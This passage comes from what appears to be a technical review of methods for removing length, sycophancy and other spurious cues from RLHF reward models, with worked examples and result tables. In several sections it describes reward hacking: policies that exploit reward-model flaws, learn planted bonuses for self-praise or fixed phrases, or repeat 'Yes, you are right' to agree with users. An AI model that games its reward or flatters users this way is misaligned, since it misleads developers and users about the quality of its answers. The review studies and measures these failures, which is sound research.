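The goal is a property that Veitch and colleagues described in 2021, in work on text classifiers, as counterfactual invariance. Write T for a prompt together with its answer, and Z for a cue such as length. T(z) is the text that would have existed if the cue had taken the value z. A score r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r( T(z) ) = r( T(z′) ) for all values z and z′.

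If a 300-word answer scores 2.1, the 100-word answer that makes the same points without the padding must also score 2.1.

Preference data normally contains only one of these two texts. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind patterning, consider the missing text very hard to produce, so they use a consequence of invariance that can be measured in ordinary data. If the score responds only to the part of the text that the cue doesn't affect, and that part is unrelated to the cue, then the score should be statistically independent of the cue. Long and short answers, for example, should have the same distribution of scores. The training objective penalises departures from this independence.

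The second assumption comes from the researchers' causal graph, and a different graph would contradict it. If skilled writers produce answers that are both better and longer, a score that ignores length is still higher on average for long answers. Forcing the score to be independent of length would then bias it against long answers, just as the zero-correlation target described earlier does.

Independence can also hold when invariance fails. For example, a reward model could score chat answers 1 if they are long and 0 if they are short, and do the reverse for maths answers. If the data has equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, half of the long answers and half of the short answers score 1, yet lengthening a short answer changes its score by a full point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition for invariance.

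Wang and colleagues test two penalties. The unconditional one compares all answers with each other, and the conditional one compares chosen answers with chosen answers and rejected with rejected. They add the conditional version because what usually matters in practice is whether the model can generate the chosen answers. Some causal graphs imply that the score should be independent of the cue only among answers with the same label, but the conditional version does not suit their own graph, in which the cue influences the label directly because human raters are biased. If raters favour length, a short answer has to be better to win. For example, if four equally common kinds of answer win 90% of the time (good and long), 70% (good and short), 30% (bad and long) and 10% (bad and short), then 75% of the long chosen answers are good, against 87.5% of the short ones, so the conditional version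 would penalise a score that tracked quality alone.

### A separate score for length

Researchers often compare later methods with ODIN, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024. ODIN's reward model computes two outputs, one for quality and one for length, from the same internal representation. Training separates the two outputs using their Pearson correlations with length, and the developer then uses only the quality output to train the policy. The only extra label is the length of each answer, which a program can count.

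A Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Suppose a reward model gives answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens scores of 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between score and length is zero, yet length completely determines the score. A penalty on the correlation would not change this reward model.

### Fitting the curve before removing it

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, respond by learning the shape of the length effect. They train an ordinary reward model, bias included. Then they train a small network c that sees only an answer's length and tries to predict its score. After that, the two models take turns of eight training steps each, where ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch:

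- the small network changes c to maximise |ρ( r, c(length) )|
- the reward model changes r to minimise Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ( r, c(length) )|.

In the three-length example, c could fit the low-high-low shape and reach a correlation of 1, so the penalty would take effect. With a perfectly fitted c, the penalty would be zero only if the average score were the same at every length.

For an ordinary reward model, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. A straight line fitted to such a curve would understate the effect of length among short answers and overstate it among long ones.

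Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. They then used each one to relabel 8,000 more pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with those of the model before DPO.

| Starting model and reward model | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when the rejected answer is longer | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Characters |
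|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 1,089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 63.2% | 1,044 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 67.3% | 757 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 1,135 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 58.0% | 61.2% | 905 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 59.5% | 61.6% | 773 |

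Overall accuracy hardly changed, because losses where the chosen answer is longer offset the gains elsewhere. The plain win rates are more persuasive, because answers became about 30% shorter and still won more often with a judge that tends to favour long ones. For Gemma, the lead over ODIN is only 0.4 points, which could easily be noise. Best-of-8 selection showed similar gains over the ordinary reward model, with plain win rates rising from 73.8% to 76.4% for Qwen and from 65.8% to 67.8% for Gemma.

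These are mild tests for a reward model. DPO here used answers already in the dataset, so the policy never generated new answers to raise its score. Zhao and colleagues left out PPO because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to settings. They also question their target of zero correlation between score and length, since people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

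Two groups of answers can have the same average score and still differ, for example if the scores of long answers are much more spread out. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) picks up such differences. It searches a family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the two groups, and reports the size of that difference. With a kernel k, a formula for how similar two numbers are, the squared value needs no search:

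MMD² = average k within group A + average k within group B − 2 × average k between A and B.

Suppose the kernel is k(a, b) = exp( −(a − b)² / 2 ), two long answers score 1 and 2, and two short ones score 0 and 1. Counting each score's similarity to itself as 1, the average similarity is 0.803 within each group and 0.587 between them, so MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.43. MMD² would be zero if both groups scored 0 and 1. If the long answers instead score −1 and 2 while the short ones still score 0 and 1, both groups average 0.5, so the correlation between score and group is zero, but MMD² is 0.57.

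Wang and colleagues sort answers into groups by the value of the cue, such as 10 to 30 bands of length, and train the reward model on

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × sum over pairs of groups of MMD( scores in one group, scores in the other ).

The paper describes the penalty as acting on the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, but its formula applies the penalty to the scores. Matching the representations would be stricter, because any score computed from them would then match too. Either way, the developer has to name the cue and record its value for every answer.

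Li and colleagues use mutual information to pursue the same kind of independence in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. Mutual information measures how much knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the score, and it is zero only when the two are independent. In the example with three lengths, if each is equally common, the mutual information is 0.92 bits even though the correlation is zero. The method shares MMD's weakness, because a score can be independent of a cue across a dataset and still change when someone edits the cue in a particular answer.

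### Four tests of the MMD penalty

Wang and colleagues carried each of their tests through to a policy trained with PPO, starting from Llama-3 8B.

To study sycophancy, they wrote prompts in which the user suggests an answer but isn't sure. They put "Yes, you are right." before the chosen answer with 80% probability, and otherwise before the rejected one. After PPO, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

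The measure may exaggerate the change. If every answer had the same chance of containing the phrase, those three shares would correspond to 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8% of answers. That chance surely differs between prompts, so the real drop could be bigger, but a policy could score 19.8% and still use the phrase in nearly every answer. The user's suggestion is also correct in every prompt, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can weaken a stock phrase, but not whether the policy would contradict a user who is wrong.

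The length test is fairer to the baseline. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with different strengths of the MMD penalty and 56 without it, many of which used a direct penalty on length instead. The policies trained with the MMD penalty had a better trade-off between length and win rate against the model before PPO. Reward models trained with a stronger MMD penalty also placed shorter answers higher when ranking 50 answers to each prompt.

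The test of what Wang and colleagues call concept bias uses a task with known correct answers. The policy is trained on data in which every positive review mentions a particular concept, such as food or price, and then classifies reviews as positive or negative. For price in Yelp restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy on reviews that don't mention the concept from 59.3% to 97.2% and reduced the measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5. For music in film reviews, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy on reviews that mention the concept from 74.0% to 55.7%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88.4%. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work, so developers have no rule for choosing between the two versions.

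For discrimination, they sorted 35,567 preference examples that mention age, gender or race into 60 demographic groups. They measured how much these attributes changed the policy's yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to prioritise a patient for a transplant. The average effect fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when gender was indicated only by a name, the conditional penalty increased its effect from 0.181 to 0.264. The general quality of the answers changed little, as judged by GPT-4o.

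### Splitting the representation without naming a cue

All these penalties protect only against cues that somebody has listed. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without the list. An ordinary reward model computes its score from its hidden state h. Their method, CausalRM, first converts h into two shorter lists of numbers, a "causal" part with 128 entries and a "non-causal" part with 512. It computes the score from the causal part alone. The loss has five terms:

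loss = Bradley-Terry loss of the score
+ 0.001 × information cost of the causal part
+ 0.001 × information cost of the non-causal part
+ 0.001 × error in rebuilding h from both parts
− 0.05 × Bradley-Terry loss of an adversary that sees only the non-causal part.

The information penalties are KL divergences from a standard normal distribution, and they penalise each part for the information it carries. The rebuilding term keeps the two parts from losing the information in h. The adversary is a small extra layer trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part. Gradient reversal trains the rest of the model to make the adversary fail, by flipping the sign of the adversary's training signal before passing it on.

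Yang and colleagues intend length and flattery to end up in the non-causal part, but the loss seems to favour putting any cue that predicts the labels in the causal part, which sets the score. If length predicts the labels, for example, including it in the causal part lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, while leaving it in the non-causal part lets the adversary use it, which raises the total loss. Only the information penalty discourages keeping such a cue in the causal part, and that penalty also applies to features that reflect real quality.

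Yang and colleagues prove that the true causal factors can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation. The proof assumes data from several environments, where the spurious factors vary between environments and the distribution of the causal part stays the same, but the training loss does not use environments. The proof also assumes that, given the causal factors, the spurious ones do not influence the reward. If raters' labels stand in for the reward, and raters prefer longer answers because of their length, then length counts as a causal factor.

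### Better results than the loss explains

CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted cue. Yang and colleagues added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. Picking the answer with the prefix, and guessing when both or neither had it, would be right on 80% of the training pairs. In the test data, each answer had a 30% chance of having the prefix, whether it was chosen or rejected. A model that always preferred the prefixed answer when only one had the prefix, and was about as accurate as CausalRM on the other pairs, would score about 62%.

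| Reward model | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training on the planted prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM (information cost, no split) | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| ODIN, with the prefix as the named cue | not reported | 66.7% |
| MMD, with the prefix as the named cue | not reported | 67.1% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

The ordinary model apparently judged responses by the prefix, while CausalRM mostly ignored it, even though nobody had identified it as a spurious cue. The reason is unclear. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy to 67.3%, and removing both information penalties lowered it to 46.0%, so the penalties seem to matter most. But a fixed phrase takes very little information to store, so one would expect the penalties to suppress it less than a judgement of quality. Yang and colleagues ran the ODIN and MMD baselines themselves, and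 those methods might do better with more tuning.

In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues edited only the final answer of a maths solution, which should affect the score. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. When they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, the score rose in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7%. A model that only checked whether the final answer matched the working would tend to lower the score both times, because either edit creates a mismatch. CausalRM therefore seems to be better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

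Among chosen maths solutions, the standard deviation of the average score across length bands was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for MMD and 0.12 for ODIN. The other reward models plotted tended to give long solutions lower scores, which is the opposite of the bias that most remedies assume.

The policy results are unusually easy to interpret, because maths problems have checkable answers. These are averages over three PPO runs, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

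| Reward model used in PPO | GSM8K and MATH | Five other maths sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM beat the ordinary reward model by more than six points on both groups of problems. GoalRM achieved most of the same gain by training the representation to distinguish preferred from rejected answers, without separating spurious factors from causal ones. The improvement may therefore come more from a generally better reward model than from removing cues. InfoRM collapsed largely because the policy stopped putting its result in the required box, so the checker could no longer read it.

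In dialogue comparisons judged by Qwen3-Max, the policy trained with CausalRM won 54.8% and lost 12.1% against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. On prompts from other datasets, it won 51.3% and lost 16.1%. Two other judge models also gave it more wins than losses. Its margin over GoalRM's policy on those other prompts was narrower, with 31.6% wins and 17.8% losses.

### Guessing the prompt from the answer

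In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for what the score should depend on rather than what it should ignore. They reason that a model should be able to guess the prompt from an answer that does what the prompt asked. They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each and trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of one answer. Using several answers per prompt helps average out the quirks of each one. The squared error of the prediction, s, is low when the answer reflects the prompt well.

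The error then enters the loss:

loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k × ( s(chosen) − s(rejected) ) ).

If k × s, where s is an answer's error, is 1 lower for the chosen answer than for the rejected one, the model must widen its score gap by one point to reach the same loss. The finished reward model does not use s, so the extra point stays in its scores. Lu and colleagues show that the fitted score equals the ordinary score minus k × s. Zhang and colleagues' length term works differently because they kept it in the finished model.

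The published settings are hard to interpret. For the 9-billion-parameter model, k is 64,000. The term is off during the first of two passes through the data, and for pairs whose chosen answer has an error more than 0.005 above the rejected answer's. Just below that cut-off, the term would shift the score gap by 320 points, although the Bradley-Terry loss is nearly flat once the gap passes about 5. If the units are as printed, most pairs whose chosen answer reflects the prompt less well have almost no effect on training, while the other pairs can push the scores apart almost without limit.

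Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs. The chosen answer had a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite of itself in 87.7% of cases, but a lower error than the rejected answer in only 48.7%, no better than chance. They take this as a sign that the error contains information the preference labels don't. However, their argument that the term strengthens the effect of the prompt's intention relies on chosen answers having lower errors on average, and in the training pairs the difference was slight.

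The resulting reward model scored 86.8% on RewardBench, up from 83.2%, while RRM retrained on the same data scored 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, RRM scored higher, at 75.5% against 74.5% for the new method. Most of the larger model's gain came from its Reasoning score, which rose from 82.9% to 89.9%. Its Safety score fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. Lu and colleagues added the cut-off because a refusal of a harmful prompt reflects little of that prompt, so the decoder penalises it.

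The new 9B reward model had clearly less length bias than the ordinary one when tested on answers that were rewritten to be longer and then shorter again with the same content. The ordinary model preferred the shorter version only 24.6% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the new one, where 50% would mean no preference. The answers selected in best-of-8 changed little. The plain win rate was 41.0% with either model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the average length fell from 1,667 to 1,611 characters. The new model was not used for reinforcement learning.

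The method assumes that artefacts of the answer are independent of the prompt. Agreement with the user and a length that suits the question both break this assumption. Lu and colleagues also note that an answer can be on topic but false. Repeating the user's words would probably make the prompt easier to guess, too, and RewardExplainer found that an existing reward model rewards answers for restating what the user has said.

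### What the comparisons cannot check

Each method gets from correlations to a causal claim by adding an assumption:

| Method | What the developer supplies | Assumption behind the causal reading |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Length | Quality has no straight-line relation to length |
| Zhao and colleagues | Length | Average quality is the same at every length |
| Wang and colleagues, unconditional MMD | The value of each named cue | Content that the cue doesn't affect is independent of the cue |
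| Wang and colleagues, conditional MMD | The value of each named cue | The same, but separately among chosen and rejected answers |
| Yang and colleagues | No cue labels | Spurious factors vary between environments and don't affect the reward |
| Lu and colleagues | Several answers to each prompt | Artefacts are independent of the prompt |

A developer can measure whether scores are independent of length, but can't check whether quality itself is independent of length, because the dataset's only evidence about quality is its labels, which may be biased. RRM's proof addresses the extreme case of this problem, where a cue coincides perfectly with quality.

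The assumptions also conflict. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from the cue to the label to represent biased raters. Yang and colleagues' theorem has no such arrow, so it covers cues that merely accompany good answers in some datasets. Both groups call their models causal, but the two models would classify a rater's taste for long answers differently.

"Causal" therefore fairly describes the aim of these methods and the graphs behind them, but training on preference pairs can't establish causality. Evidence for it has to come from changing one feature and measuring the effect on the score, as Yang and colleagues did with final answers and Lu and colleagues did with length. Testing the MMD and fitted-curve models this way for length, using RATE's double rewriting, would show whether independence from length across a dataset carries over to individual answers.

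Another option is to collect the missing information along with the label. ReCouPLe, a method published at ICLR in 2026, uses written reasons for each preference. In the PRISM example about South Africa's president, a rater who added "it names the right person" would have explained why GPT-4's answer won, if that was the real reason. But people don't always know why they prefer something, and a rater swayed by length might well write that the answer was more thorough.

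## Whether better reward-model scores produce better policies

Developers correct a reward model to get a better policy, but most of the evidence for the remedies so far is accuracy on fixed test answers. That accuracy can rise without the policy improving, because training moves the policy towards answers outside the test set, including some that the reward model overrates.

### A small error and a long search

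In a hypothetical case, 1% of a policy's answers exploit a flaw in the reward model. These answers are worthless but score at least one point more than all the others. The reward model ranks the other answers perfectly. In a random pair of the policy's answers, the ranking is wrong only when exactly one is an exploit, so accuracy is 1 − 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 98%. Accuracy could be 100% on a benchmark of answers from other models, which may never use this exploit.

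| How the score is used | Share of exploits in the output |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% |
| Best of 4 | 4% |
| Best of 16 | 15% |
| Best of 64 | 47% |
| Optimal policy with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | over 99% |

Best-of-N is the mildest test of a reward model because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. If the policy writes an exploit once in a million answers, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million. The KL-regularised optimum has no such limit. At β = 0.1, if the exploit scores two points higher than the other answers, its odds against them rise by a factor of nearly 500 million, and it would make up almost all of the policy's answers.

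DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model is a harder test, since the policy can learn a bias from the labels and show it more strongly than the sampled answers did. But the reward model doesn't score anything the policy writes after the pairs are labelled, so the policy can't discover new exploits by trial and error.

In online training, such as PPO or iterative DPO, each round makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common in the next, so the policy can gradually reach an exploit that it would almost never have written at the start. This fits Zhang and colleagues' experiment with planted formatting biases, in which PPO and iterative DPO increased the use of bold text far more than one round of DPO did.

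### What RewardBench 2 predicts

In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts results in actual use. For best-of-N, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they scored highest.

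This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones, but weaker evidence about small differences between them. The 113 models covered a wide range of scores, and a correlation over a wide range can be high even if a two-point difference is meaningless. Debiasing often changes the score by only a few points.

The benchmark's categories also differ in how well they predict best-of-N results. Factuality had the highest correlation. Focus, where RRM made nearly all its gains, and Ties had lower ones. Ties uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" and checks that the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Of the six categories, it comes closest to what tie labels are supposed to teach. Malik and colleagues note that none of their seven tests directly measures the skills in Focus or Ties, so the weak correlations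 don't show that those skills are useless.

The results were different for PPO. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models and averaged each policy's scores over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

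Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse, often failing to improve the policy at all. Most of these came from a different starting model than the policy. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu 3 8B SFT, although both models derive from the same Llama base model. Performance also dropped when the reward model had trained only on Skywork's preference data and PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove the difference, and other reward-model benchmarks predicted PPO results just as poorly.

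Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model. Developers can do this with reweighted data and counterfactual pairs by using them to train a new reward model from the policy's own base model. However, the correction may not carry over to a different base model. Patterning's weights, for example, transferred well between Gemma models but poorly to Llama.

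The PPO experiment wasn't designed to detect reward hacking. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found during training, across several settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would be reported at its peak score. This choice may partly explain the plateau. A reward model's resistance to exploitation could still matter to a developer who has no outside tests for deciding when to stop training.

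### Two judges with nearly equal accuracy

Lai, Huang and colleagues report a collapse of this kind in *R-Align* (2026). They study generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment of two answers before choosing one. They compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a "reward reasoning model" by Guo and colleagues that is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' RRM. They used each model to supervise the training of a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions.

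The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy also kept improving on outside tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. With RRM-32B, its average on those tests collapsed. The two judges' accuracies had given no warning of this, but their written reasons differed:

| Test set | Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | 74.1% | 74.7% |
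| | Correct choices with an unsound reason | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | Accuracy | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| | Correct choices with an unsound reason | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | Accuracy | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| | Correct choices with an unsound reason | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In the paper's example, a user froze during a presentation, and the better answer offers sympathy and practical advice, partly in a list. A judge that prefers that answer because of the list chooses correctly, but a policy trained with that judge will learn to write lists.

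Lai and colleagues define a fidelity score as the share of pairs in which both the choice and the reason are right. Across all their policies, fidelity correlated with average performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test set, while accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

The contrast depends heavily on the one failed run. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's scores for the six policies trained with other judges gives 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. So accuracy was a reasonable guide to the judges that worked, but not to the one that failed. Six policies are too few to say with confidence that fidelity is the better guide among working judges.

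The published correlations also imply that the RRM-32B policy averaged about 54.8 in this comparison, against 53.9 before training and 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge. If that figure comes from the end of training, the collapse removed most of the policy's gains and left it about as good as before training.

Training a judge only on whether its choices are right can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align instead rewards the judge only when its choice is right and its reason matches a reference. With R-Align, the share fell to 29.2%, and the policy trained with its judge averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the accuracy-only judge.

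The soundness measure may favor judges whose reasoning resembles Gemini 3 Pro's, because Gemini wrote the reference reasons and decided whether other judges' reasons matched them. The measure also relies on judges' stated reasons, which may not be what determined their choices. Ordinary reward models give no reasons, so the nearest equivalent for them is to edit one feature of an answer and check whether the score changes.

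### The spread of the scores

Even a reward model with no errors can be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that policy training also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this by the reward variance:

variance = ½ × average of [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ]²,

where y and y′ are two answers drawn from the policy. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it contains no information about the variance.

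Suppose a policy writes good and bad answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are 100% accurate, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3). That minimum is about 12 times as long for the second reward model.

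Multiplying all the second model's scores by 40 would fix this example, and developers often rescale scores for this reason. But rescaling on a general dataset doesn't always help. A reward model might clearly separate gibberish from fluent text while scoring all fluent answers about the same. A weak policy would improve quickly when trained on those scores, but a strong one would hardly improve. The right reward model therefore depends on the policy. This fits the PPO results above, although low variance may not have caused those failures.

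Razin and colleagues also prove that a policy can improve much more slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate model could, for instance, score the single best answer far above the rest and rank all the others backwards. It would be right only on pairs that include the best answer, but training would still move the policy towards that answer. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory, and in some cases training on a learned reward with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

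Debiasing can slow training because a spurious cue contributes to the variance of the reward scores. If length accounts for three-quarters of the variance and is unrelated to the rest, removing it cuts the variance to a quarter and makes the minimum training time about 1.6 times as long. After the same number of steps, the policy trained on corrected scores might write shorter answers partly because it has moved less from its starting point. A fair comparison would match the two policies on their KL divergence from the starting model. Scaling up the corrected scores instead would enlarge all the remaining score differences, including any that come from other cues.

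Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so this problem doesn't affect it. This may partly explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

### What each debiasing method has shown

The table lists the evidence about policies for each method, from no policy test to online training. Arrows run from the result with the ordinary reward model to the result with the corrected one.

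| Method | Optimiser | Policy measure | Result | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, patterning | None | None | None | Any effect on a policy |
| Liu and colleagues, DynaCF | None | None | None | Any effect on a policy |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, penalty pairs | None | None | None | Any effect on a policy |
| He and colleagues, RewardExplainer | None | None | None | Any effect on a policy |
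| Fein and colleagues, removing a direction | Best of 64 | Correct maths answers | 62.1% → 62.8% | Trained policies |
| Lu and colleagues, guessing the prompt | Best of 8 | Plain win rate | 41.0% → 41.0% | Trained policies |
| Zhao and colleagues, fitted length curve | Best of 8, DPO | Plain win rate after DPO | 61.7% → 67.3% (Qwen), 59.8% → 61.6% (Gemma) | Training on the policy's own answers |
| ODIN, as run by other teams | DPO | Plain win rate | 41.1% → 37.1% in RRM's test, 61.7% → 63.2% (Qwen) in Zhao and colleagues' | Online training, in these tests |
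| Liu and colleagues, RRM | Best-of-N, DPO | Plain win rate after DPO | 41.1% → 43.3%, with shorter answers | Online training |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Crome | Best-of-N, DPO | Length-controlled win rate after DPO | 52.4% → 59.9% | Online training |
| Singhal and colleagues, balancing by length | PPO | Wins against the ordinary policy | 57% on Stack, 44% on RLCD | A policy for WebGPT |
| Kim and colleagues, length and content rewrites | PPO | Plain win rate | 28.5% → 30.7% and 32.6% | A control rewarded only for length |
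| Cai and colleagues, length limits in prompts | PPO, DPO | Wins against the starting model after PPO | 38.3% → 44.1%, 40.3% → 49.3% | Length needs that the prompt doesn't state |
| Wang and colleagues, MMD penalty | PPO | Prompts where all 50 answers contain a planted phrase | 92.7% → 19.8% | Whether the policy corrects a mistaken user |
| Yang and colleagues, CausalRM | PPO | Correct answers on GSM8K and MATH | 67.8% → 74.0% | Whether removing cues caused the gain |

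The two reweighting methods from 2026 are among those with no reported policy results. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report only accuracy on reward-model benchmarks, and the DynaCF paper lists interactive training among the uses still to be evaluated. DynaCF raised the 4-billion-parameter model's RewardBench 2 score from 63.5% to 66.1%. Both scores are in the range where Malik and colleagues found that PPO results hardly varied. Malik and colleagues used different reward models, so the comparison is only a hint, but it gives little reason to expect that the higher score alone would produce a better policy.

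Balancing by length is the only reweighting method in the table with a PPO result, and that result is mixed.

Five of the fifteen methods were used to train policies with PPO, and their results are encouraging on balance. CausalRM has the most solid result, measured on maths answers that can be checked. Eight of the eleven methods with a policy result rely on a model judge for the measure in the table, which makes much of the evidence only as reliable as the judge.

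### Win rates that adjust for length

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In simplified form, the adjustment fits

log-odds of winning = a + b × (length difference)

across many prompts and reports σ(a), the predicted win rate when the lengths are equal.

The adjustment is useful for comparing policies in general, but it causes a problem here because the remedies also correct for length. Consider a policy whose answers are half as long as the baseline's and win 40% of the time. If the fit attributes the whole shortfall to length, the adjusted rate is 50%, whatever the policy left out. That figure is right if the policy cut only padding and the judge likes long answers. But if the policy left out a warning about a drug interaction, the judge had good reason to mark it down, and 40% is the right figure.

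A remedy that shortens answers can therefore raise the adjusted rate a lot without improving them. This is probably why RRM's policy and Kim and colleagues' policies gained far more on the adjusted rate than on the plain rate.

Some evidence suggests that corrections cut useful length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues that tested two remedies, balancing the data by length and splitting the score into quality and length parts. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. A policy trained on such a reward model would probably write answers that are too short for those prompts, and some of these failures would not show up in a length-controlled win rate.

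The plain win rate has the opposite fault of penalising short answers whenever the judge prefers long ones, which makes it the stricter test for a policy that writes shorter answers. Prompts that need a long answer are also worth scoring separately.

### Judges that share the reward model's tastes

Adjusting for length does not correct for a judge's other preferences. If the reward model and the judge both give higher scores to confident wording, a policy that learns to sound confident will score higher with both without becoming more accurate.

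The results in *R-Align* show that a policy's measured improvement can depend heavily on the choice of test. Five of the eight tests have answers that a program or an answer key can check, and three use a model judge to assess conversation. For all six listed policies, the average fell on the checkable tests and rose sharply on the judged ones. The best policy's checkable average fell from 57.8 to 57.0, while its judged average rose from 47.4 to 69.5. The training prompts came from ordinary chats, so one would expect conversation to improve most, and the pattern doesn't prove reward hacking. Lai and colleagues treat the losses as a familiar side effect of this kind of training. But the overall averages, which they used to validate their fidelity score, mostly reflect the model judges' ratings.

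A more controlled test comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. (They are a third team, separate from those behind patterning and the MMD penalty.) In rubric-based training, a language model scores each answer against written criteria, and that score is the reward. To create a known bias, they added a bonus:

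training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0).

The planted features were certain words, a fixed format, a blessing, and praise of the answer itself. Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction following and on health questions, with one feature per run, and the clean score was recorded. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus for the planted feature. The training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell.

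They then ran outside tests. Arena-Hard uses a model judge to compare answers in pairs:

| Training | Test of the trained skill | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 (instructions), 42.8 (health) | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Instructions, no bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Instructions, bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Instructions, bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
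| Instructions, bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Health, no bonus | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Health, bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Health, bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Health, bonus for blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

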